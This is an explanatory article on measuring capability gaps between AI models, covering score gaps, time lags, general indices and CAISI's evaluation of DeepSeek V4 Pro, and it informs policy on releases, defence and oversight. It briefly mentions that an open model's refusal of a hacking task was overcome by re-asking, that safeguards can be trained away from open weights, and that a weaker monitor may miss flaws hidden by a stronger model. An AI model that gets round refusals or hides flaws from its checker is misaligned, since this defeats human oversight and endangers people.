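# How to measure capability gaps between AI systems for risk decisions

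## What a capability gap is and which decisions turn on it

A capability gap is the difference in what two AI systems can do on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. Researchers measure such gaps between companies, between countries, and very often between models anyone can download and models developers keep on their own servers. People cite the results in arguments about risk decisions, such as whether a developer should publish a model, how quickly organisations need to repair their software, and whether to rely on one AI system to check another.

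A model can have several capability gaps at once. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released the language model GLM-5.2. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as well on hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking tasks. Neither number measures how much better the leading models were on the day GLM-5.2 came out.

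### Score gap and time lag

The score gap is the difference between two systems' scores on one date, in percentage points or index points. The time lag is the time since a leading system first reached the trailing system's current score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that tracks models on one general index, calculates the lag at release as D − T, where D is the release date of a downloadable model with score S and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. On that index, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months and nine points behind.

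The frontier is the set of leading systems at a given date. Anyone who uses the term should say whether it includes models that developers have built but not released, because including them can make the measured lag behind the frontier longer but never shorter.

On a graph of scores against dates, the leader and the follower are two rising curves. The score gap is the vertical distance between them on a given day. The time lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's current point back to where the leader's curve reached the same score. Suppose the leader starts at 100 and gains one point a month for a year, then two points a month, and the follower reaches each score exactly six months later.

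| Month | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 100 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 15 | 118 | 109 | 9 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 124 | 112 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 136 | 124 | 12 points | 6 months |

The score gap doubles after the leader speeds up, even though the lag stays the same. Dividing the score gap by the leader's monthly rate of progress gives the lag, which is six months whether the gap is six points at one point a month or twelve points at two points a month. In month 15, the right rate is 1.5 points a month, the leader's average over the previous six months.

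Real rates have changed by more than this. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models rose 6 points a year. A steady six-month lag would be a gap of three points at the slower rate and seven at the faster one.

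Dividing the score gap by the yearly rate of progress gives only a rough estimate of the lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best downloadable models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months. Part of the mismatch arises because the frontier was advancing faster than that, from about 155 in mid-December 2025 to about 162 in late April 2026. At that speed 8 points take a little over five months. The rest probably arises because scores rise in jumps. A new leading model immediately widens the score gap, but it doesn't change the lag of a model already released if that lag is measured at release.

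A lag also looks backwards. It measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which can differ from the time the follower needs to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the two in a mathematical model of two rival countries. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing knowledge from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At first, this absorbed knowledge accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less to absorb as the gap shrinks, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any country, but they show that the lag alone doesn't determine how long catching up takes.

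Whether a capability gap closes can also depend on the scale used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers two developers whose effective computing power grows exponentially, one faster than the other. It proves that if a measure has an upper limit and extra computing power never lowers the score, the gap between the two scores eventually shrinks to zero, because both approach the same value. In symbols, if P(C) is the score at computing power C, then P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) goes to zero as t grows, for any growth factors b > a > 1. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap can persist or widen forever.

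The right measure depends on what people want from the system. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time is less than one percentage point ahead of one that succeeds 99% of the time, but it fails a tenth as often. Someone who checks each short piece of work may barely notice the difference, but someone who wants a thousand steps done without a mistake will notice it. A test is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A narrowing score gap on a saturated test is poor evidence that the trailing system is catching up.

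### Terms for models and tests

An open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model, such as GPT-5.2, is available only through its developer's service. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot take back an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as central to managing the risk. The paper comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2.

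A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One CAISI benchmark has 58 advanced high-school mathematics problems, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right. The questions in a held-out benchmark stay private, so that models cannot have trained on them. In one of CAISI's held-out benchmarks, a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language.

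Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and attributes this to likely differences in instructions, harness and computing budget.

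Weak elicitation of the trailing model makes a gap look wider than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its tests probably understate slightly what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to optimise them. Giving every model the same prompt does not fix this, since a prompt may suit one model and not another. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to score all answers by the same rules, but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to learn what each model can do.

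Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. A trial might give half a group of novices a model and the other half only a search engine, then count how many in each half finish a laboratory procedure. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from tools already available. A model that explains how to pick a cheap lock adds almost none, because videos already teach it.

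### Ability, permission and results

Claims about capability gaps often don't distinguish between what a model can do, what its safeguards let a user do, and what a user achieves with it. Each needs its own test, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists capability tests, safeguard tests and studies of human uplift as separate kinds of evaluation.

CAISI's procedure shows why ability and safeguards should be measured separately. To measure ability, CAISI tested the leading closed models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off. Otherwise, every blocked request would have counted as a failure, and the models would have looked weaker than they are. To measure safeguards, it tested the public versions of closed models. Those versions are the relevant ones for a person with an ordinary account, who does face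 the blocks.

A developer's restrictions on use are a much weaker barrier when a model's weights are open. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Even retraining is sometimes unnecessary. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

Results also depend on who is using the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on published tricks, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI company. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which keeps some users out at first. But a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it for everyone else. Even then, a novice may fail because they lack equipment or practical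 skill, and no benchmark score measures this.

### Three decisions and the comparison each needs

**Misuse.** A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or a government deciding whether to restrict them, needs to know what the release would add to an attacker's capabilities. The natural comparison is with what the attacker already has, which may be far from the frontier. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, was greater than the risk from lesser AI models or other technology such as search engines, and came from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

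By this standard, a model well behind the frontier can add a great deal if no earlier open-weight model could do the dangerous task, while a model level with the frontier can add little if a competitor published an equally capable one last month. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a model with existing tools and closed models, but they then scale testing by its distance from the closed frontier, with intensive testing and outside audits for a release that exceeds it and lighter measures for one well below it. That rule is quick to apply, but a model well below the frontier may still be the first of its kind that an attacker can run unobserved. Their advice to test the model as a capable attacker could retrain it is sounder, since the downloadable version is only the starting point.

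Marginal risk can be a misleading guide because each release looks harmless if it only slightly exceeds the one before, even as the baseline rises. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that such small increases can add up to a large one. NTIA likewise says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also acknowledges that most research examines models already released, so the evidence for holding a model back may come only after its release.

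**Defence.** The time lag is especially useful for decisions about defence. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) offers an explanation for this lag. As training becomes more efficient, every developer gets more performance for the same money, but the developer with the most to spend crosses any new threshold first.

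The lag has to be measured on tasks relevant to the decision. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists 2026 results that include lags of four months on the general index, six to seven on hacking and about seven on reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch measured them at different dates, so they are not strictly comparable, but a defender who used the general figure to estimate the hacking lag could be wrong by months. A past lag also does not predict future lags. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in frontier capability.

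Defenders cannot use all of the lag. In his model of rival countries, Gan subtracts the delay in acting from the catch-up time to get the period in which a response is still possible. The same subtraction applies to software. If the lag is six months, and defenders wait one month for access to the leading model and then need three months to find and install fixes, they have two months to spare.

**Oversight.** An AI company may use one model to review the code or monitor the actions of another, and it may prefer a weaker model as the checker because it has more reason to trust that model. The company needs to know whether the checker can judge the stronger system's work. A gap measured in months is nearly useless for this decision, and a score gap on a general benchmark is only slightly more useful. Judging work is sometimes much easier than doing it, as with a completed sudoku, but it can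 also be harder, as when a stronger programmer has hidden a flaw in thousands of lines of code. The company can test the checker directly by giving it work from the stronger system, with known faults in some of it, and counting the faults it catches and the false alarms it raises.

Risk can rise even if the rate of success stays constant. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if a model misbehaves in a fixed share ε of cases and the harm per case grows by a factor r each period, the expected harm after t periods is εrᵗ, which grows without limit when r is greater than one. The same arithmetic applies to a checker that misses 2% of harmful actions every year while the system it watches becomes able to do more damage with each one.

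## How general indices measure the lag of open-weight models

Most published figures for the lag of open-weight models come from general indices, which combine results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Examples are Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and two indices from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Estimates made in 2026 range from two to ten months, partly because analysts choose different start and end points for the lag and include different tests.

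### How many benchmarks become one score

Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, so a plain average of their scores would not work. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmarks in common. But models released in between have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder the new ones are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the index, describes this as stitching benchmarks together onto a single scale.

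Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Near the middle of the range, a lead of ten percentage points corresponds to about five ECI points on WeirdML but only two on ARC-AGI.

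Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only benchmark scores. The *Rosetta Stone* paper found that estimated capability rises roughly linearly over time even though the fit doesn't use release dates, which is some evidence that the scale captures something real. A model gets a score only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%, since results near the extremes barely help to estimate its capability.

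The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index with new results. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the May 2026 data and 10.7 points ahead in the September data. A reported score gap should therefore include the date of the data as well as the dates of the models.

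An index like this is cheap because it mostly reuses existing results, and outsiders can repeat the calculation because Epoch publishes its data and code. It also makes it possible to compare the lag in 2023 with the lag in 2026. A single benchmark rarely allows this, because the best models saturate it in the meantime. No other method of following the general trend covers as many models over as long a period for so little money.

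A general score can hide a specialised ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. This matters for decisions about misuse because a model trained mainly to find software flaws could get an unremarkable ECI score. Epoch keeps a separate index for hacking ability.

### Reading a lag from the scores

The scores below, from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, are enough to work out a lag by hand. The first four models are closed and each led the index when it came out. Kimi K3 is Moonshot's open-weight model.

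| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was 133 days behind on 16 July. But the two models are only 1.2 points apart, well within the uncertainty of either score. If that counts as a tie, the lag is measured from 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier above that level, and it shrinks to 84 days. The interval around Kimi K3's score is five points wide, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's 14 points a year. A lag of a few months for one model is therefore close to the smallest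 the index can detect.

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured the horizontal distance (the lag in time) between the open and closed curves at every score where both existed, for models released since January 2023. It counted near-ties as matches, so DeepSeek-V2 was treated as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, though it scored 125 against GPT-4's 126. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch gave as three months in its headline. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was level with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared in September 2024.

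The May 2026 estimate of four months and 8 points came from a different calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available and the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index. An open model counted as matching an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

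The tie rule therefore changes the answer by half. It also helps explain why the lag is only four months for an 8-point gap. A model that comes out ahead in one in twenty refits is probably the weaker model. The lenient rule is a sensible precaution for a defender who wants to know when attackers might already have a capability, but the strict rule is fairer for judging the claim that open models have matched a closed one.

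The rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The two estimates cover different periods and average over different things, and four months lies inside the earlier interval. The May score gap is estimated more precisely, at 7 to 11 points, but that range also overlaps almost entirely with the earlier one.

### How the lag grows between releases

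*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. It reports how many days each major open-weight model lagged behind publicly available closed models on the day its weights came out. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag, counted from the release of Fable 5.1, had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed, although the model itself had not changed.

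The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes the weights of a model that scores higher than the current open leader. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, scored below that leader, at 323. This put it 175 days behind, and the overall lag kept rising.

A lag at release can be converted into an average lag if every leading open release is L days behind on the day it appears and the next one follows I days later. The lag after t days is L + t, so it rises evenly from L to just under L + I and averages L + I/2. With a release lag of 64 days and 90 days between releases, the lag runs from 64 to 154 days and averages 109, or about three and a half months. Someone could therefore truthfully call those open models two months behind or five months behind, depending on when they measured the lag.

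The formula assumes that each release has the same lag, that each one beats the previous best open model, and that releases come at equal intervals. Uneven intervals increase the average lag, because more days fall within the long intervals. If releases alternate between 30 and 150 days apart, the mean interval is still 90 days, but the average time since the last release is 65 days rather than 45. The average lag is then 129 days.

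The score gap follows the same cycle, except that it jumps when a new closed model comes out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap, measured from Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5, at five ECI points on 1 September 2026. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 that day. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, almost nine points above Kimi K3's September score.

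Epoch's four-month lag is an average over all days, so it includes the waits between releases, while Raschka's 64 days is the lowest point of one cycle. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that open models have caught up by two months.

### Longer lags on private tests

*How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks, separating public tests from private, or held-out, ones. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so the lag at each of those thresholds is 4.3 months.

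Across about 110 crossings, open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The lag on both sets was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

These waits differ from release lags in Raschka's sense because a new open model often passes several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models crossed long before. One data point for Kimi K2.5 is ten months, for example, although the model as a whole was not ten months behind. If the frontier rises steadily, the waits range from L to L + I and again average L + I/2. The public figure can therefore be compared with Epoch's four to six months, and agrees with it. The private figure is about twice as long.

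The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, or fail to remove public test questions from the training data. Epoch gives a similar reason for thinking that its own estimate is too low. A recent change to the Intelligence Index also supports this explanation. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one rose from 3 points to 12. The company also changed the subjects, and points on the two versions are not the same size, so private questions may not account for the whole increase.

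Other factors could make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI questions pass through closed developers' servers during testing. If either kind of access raised closed models' scores, those models crossed the thresholds too early. Testers who want to keep questions from an open model's developer may run the model through another hosting company, where a faulty set-up can lower its score. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

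On the public side, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, may instead flatter the open models, because all their first crossings come from scores that the analysts added by hand from public reports or the developers' own. The two sets of benchmarks also test different skills. All three tests classed as reasoning are private, so a weakness in reasoning would be hard to distinguish from an effect of private questions. The evidence makes a longer lag on unfamiliar tasks likely, but it does not establish that the true lag is double the lag on public benchmarks.

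The lag measured on a single private test can differ even more from the lag on a general index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of WeirdML alone, found that open models had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 models 11 months after o1-preview appeared. On ECI, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview within about four months of its release.

### From months to task length

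A lag in months gives little idea of what the trailing model can't do. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, converts the lag into the length of task that a model can handle, using time horizons estimated by METR, a research organisation. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Mozilla's fit to the METR data puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed models, whose time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. That lag is 0.8 doublings (4.4 / 5.5), so the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the leading open one can. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so a model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven hours.

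A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. The open model will therefore fail many tasks shorter than seven hours and complete some longer ones. Mozilla's conclusion that either model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve is much too simple. A user who needs 95% reliability, or an attacker who needs only one success in ten tries, would have to compare the models at a success rate other than 50%.

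ECI offers a rough check on the ratio. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon. The average gap of 8 points would then be 1.6 doublings, which would make the closed model's time horizon about three times as long as the open model's. The other conversion starts from nearly the same lag, about four months, but gives a ratio of less than two. The relation between ECI and time horizons may have changed since the launch, and 8 points is a large gap for a four-month lag. The ratio is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate, too uncertain to use for planning.

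The 1.74 figure also describes the gap at only one point in time. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than the 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the gap of 0.8 doublings would shrink by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or 0.075 doublings, each month and disappear in about eleven months. But adding or removing a few releases could change either rate considerably, so the calculation is a poor basis for expecting parity.

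### A forecast of zero lag

A trend line drawn in June 2026 shows how such an extrapolation can fail. Dborin (2026) plotted the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post from the company Doubleword. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026.

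Dborin, Doubleword's founder, did not trust the line and repeated the exercise on 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks. The average lag across them stayed almost flat for the whole period, at just under five months. The lag on coding dropped from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks grew moderately.

On 3 December, Raschka found that open models lagged closed ones by 93 days. That analysis used the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index, so it does not exactly test the line's forecast of zero lag. But zero lag would mean that an open model matched the best closed one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind. The Intelligence Index does not support the forecast either. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on its new version, and the best open model, again Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against the leader's 58.

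The flat average of five months came closer, though it was still almost two months too long by Raschka's measure. Dborin's breakdown suggests why the straight line predicted poorly. Much of the apparent catching up was in coding, where the lag had fallen by more than a year. Only a month or two of that lag remained, so coding could not keep reducing the overall lag at the same rate, and in most other subjects the lag was growing.

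Anyone extending such a trend line should first check whether the lag is falling on most of the component tests. The release cycle can also distort the result, because a line that ends just after a strong open-weight release will project a smaller lag than one that ends the day before.

### Models that developers have not released

All these estimates measure the distance to closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch similarly says of its own estimate that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that a system without enough public results gets no score. For example, Epoch's May data marked Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and left its ECI column blank.

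The choice of start date can change a lag a lot. Epoch's records give 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 model, and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version Epoch scored. Measuring from December instead of April would add 117 days to the lag of an open model that matched o3, assuming the December version was as good. That increase is as long as Epoch's average lag.

No such earlier date is available for most closed models, so nobody outside the companies can correct the figures. The measured lag is still the right one for comparing what the public, including attackers, can use. But it understates how far ahead the leading companies' research is, and how much of a head start defenders have when they get access to a model before its release.

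Open developers also hold models back briefly. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before Moonshot published the weights, so the lag was shorter than 64 days for users of Moonshot's own service. Anyone who wanted to run the model privately or remove its safeguards had to wait until 4 November.

A change in how long companies withhold models can also create a false trend in the measured lag. Suppose open developers always match a closed model eight months after its developer finishes it. If the closed developer releases its models one month after finishing them, the lag measured from release dates is seven months. If it starts waiting four months, the measured lag falls to four months, and open models appear to be catching up even though open developers still take eight months to match a finished model.

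## DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, an open-weight model. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2026) estimated that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about 3 to 6 months on reasoning. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) put the overall lag at about eight months, judging V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI also noted that DeepSeek's own test results, taken at face value, made V4 Pro about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The two-month figure is therefore CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data rather than DeepSeek's own estimate.

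### Where the results differ

CAISI's results for V4 Pro and two closed models are below. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the comparison, and the benchmarks are ordered from its widest lead over V4 Pro to its narrowest.

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
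| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Latent capability | All | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

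V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking exercises, and 34 points behind on PortBench, the private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language. The gap was only six points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and between zero and three points on the three mathematics competitions.

The two-month figure compares V4 Pro with models like Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 is the fairer model to test it against. Almost the whole dispute is about results on three benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where Opus 4.6 averaged 56% and V4 Pro 41%. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro was slightly ahead, with 87.8% against 87.2%.

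DeepSeek's main comparison included just two of these nine benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on four of the seven that DeepSeek left out, so the table doesn't really support the conclusion that DeepSeek reported only flattering results. But the comparison didn't include any test of hacking or abstract puzzles, and V4 Pro was weak at both.

DeepSeek and CAISI both ran GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, but their results matched only on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek reported 90.1% for V4 Pro on that test, and CAISI reproduced the result to check that it had set the model up properly. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI's scores were 74% and 79%, which is over six points lower for V4 Pro but less than two points lower for Opus 4.6.

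The harness may explain some of the difference. DeepSeek used its own, which allowed up to 500 steps and a context window of 512,000 tokens (word fragments). CAISI gave every model the same simple harness and a total budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task. Equal budgets make models easier to compare, but they can understate the capability of a model that needs more tokens to perform well.

### From test results to a lag in months

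CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed, but the eight-month figure comes from a larger set of results covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

To combine them, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, the family of methods behind Epoch AI's index. Epoch's version works with average benchmark scores. CAISI's works with individual tasks. Each model has a latent capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

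p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because difficulty is the only task property it includes. CAISI left out the slope that Epoch's formula includes because the simpler model predicted results well.

Like Epoch's, the fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and within each domain gave each benchmark equal weight. In a standard maximum-likelihood fit, a model's capability is then the value of θ for which

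Σ wⱼxⱼ = Σ wⱼσ(θ − δⱼ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model solved task j and 0 if it did not, and wⱼ is the task's weight. The model's weighted score has to equal the score the formula predicts for it. Two models that attempt the same tasks and get the same weighted score therefore get the same capability, whichever tasks they solved.

CAISI then converted θ to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. CAISI later wrote, in its assessment of GLM-5.2, that 400 points on this scale correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance of success means odds of 3.

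Finally, CAISI converted the gap from points into months by plotting the scores against release dates and fitting trend lines through the US and Chinese frontier models. The US line ran about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Comparing V4 Pro's release date with that of GPT-5, which scored similarly, gives the same lag. One oddly timed release can't move a trend-line estimate much, but the estimate assumes that progress is steady.

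If GPT-5 scored about 800, the leading score rose by 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the margin of ±28 points on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks of progress in either direction. That is too small to explain the difference between a two-month gap and an eight-month gap, but a different choice of tests might explain it.

### One latent gap, very different score gaps

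GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. Under the one-parameter model, this ratio is the same for every task, because the odds of success are e^(θ − δ) and the task's difficulty, δ, cancels in the ratio.

The difference in percentage points varies by task. When V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, its odds are 1, and multiplying them by 14 gives a 93% chance. The same calculation for a very hard task and a very easy one gives the following.

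| Task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 12.5% | 11.5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Very easy | 98% | 99.9% | 2 points |

Depending on the task, a report could therefore describe the same model as "two per cent behind" or 43 points behind. Even the small gap on the easy task isn't trivial, since V4 Pro fails about 14 times as often as the other model.

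However, no single row of CAISI's results shows a fourteenfold difference in odds. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of about five. One reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. If a test had equal numbers of the three tasks above, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 69%. The odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only 2.2, although the odds on each task differ by a factor of 14. CAISI therefore needs results on individual tasks, and nobody can recover its latent scores from the published percentages.

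The same formula shows why a saturated test provides little information about a model's capability. The information from each task is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. One task that a model has an even chance of solving is as informative as six or seven tasks that it solves 96% of the time. All three models scored at least 92% on CAISI's three mathematics competitions, so those competitions could hardly have revealed a large gap between the models.

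DeepSeek's own results show this too. On problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.7%. On Apex, a much harder set, V4 Pro scored 38.3% and Gemini 60.9%. Anyone who saw only the first result would think the two models were equally good at mathematics. CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. It was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 33.5 points behind on the hacking benchmark Cybench.

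There is some evidence that odds are a better unit than percentage points for comparing gaps across tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the scores of six models on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap of one percentage point on the old test corresponded to about 1.3 points on the new one. When the gaps were measured in the logarithm of the odds, the unit of θ, the ratio was 0.98, so they were almost the same size on both tests. But with only six models, the comparison would reliably detect only departures from equality of about 25% or more.

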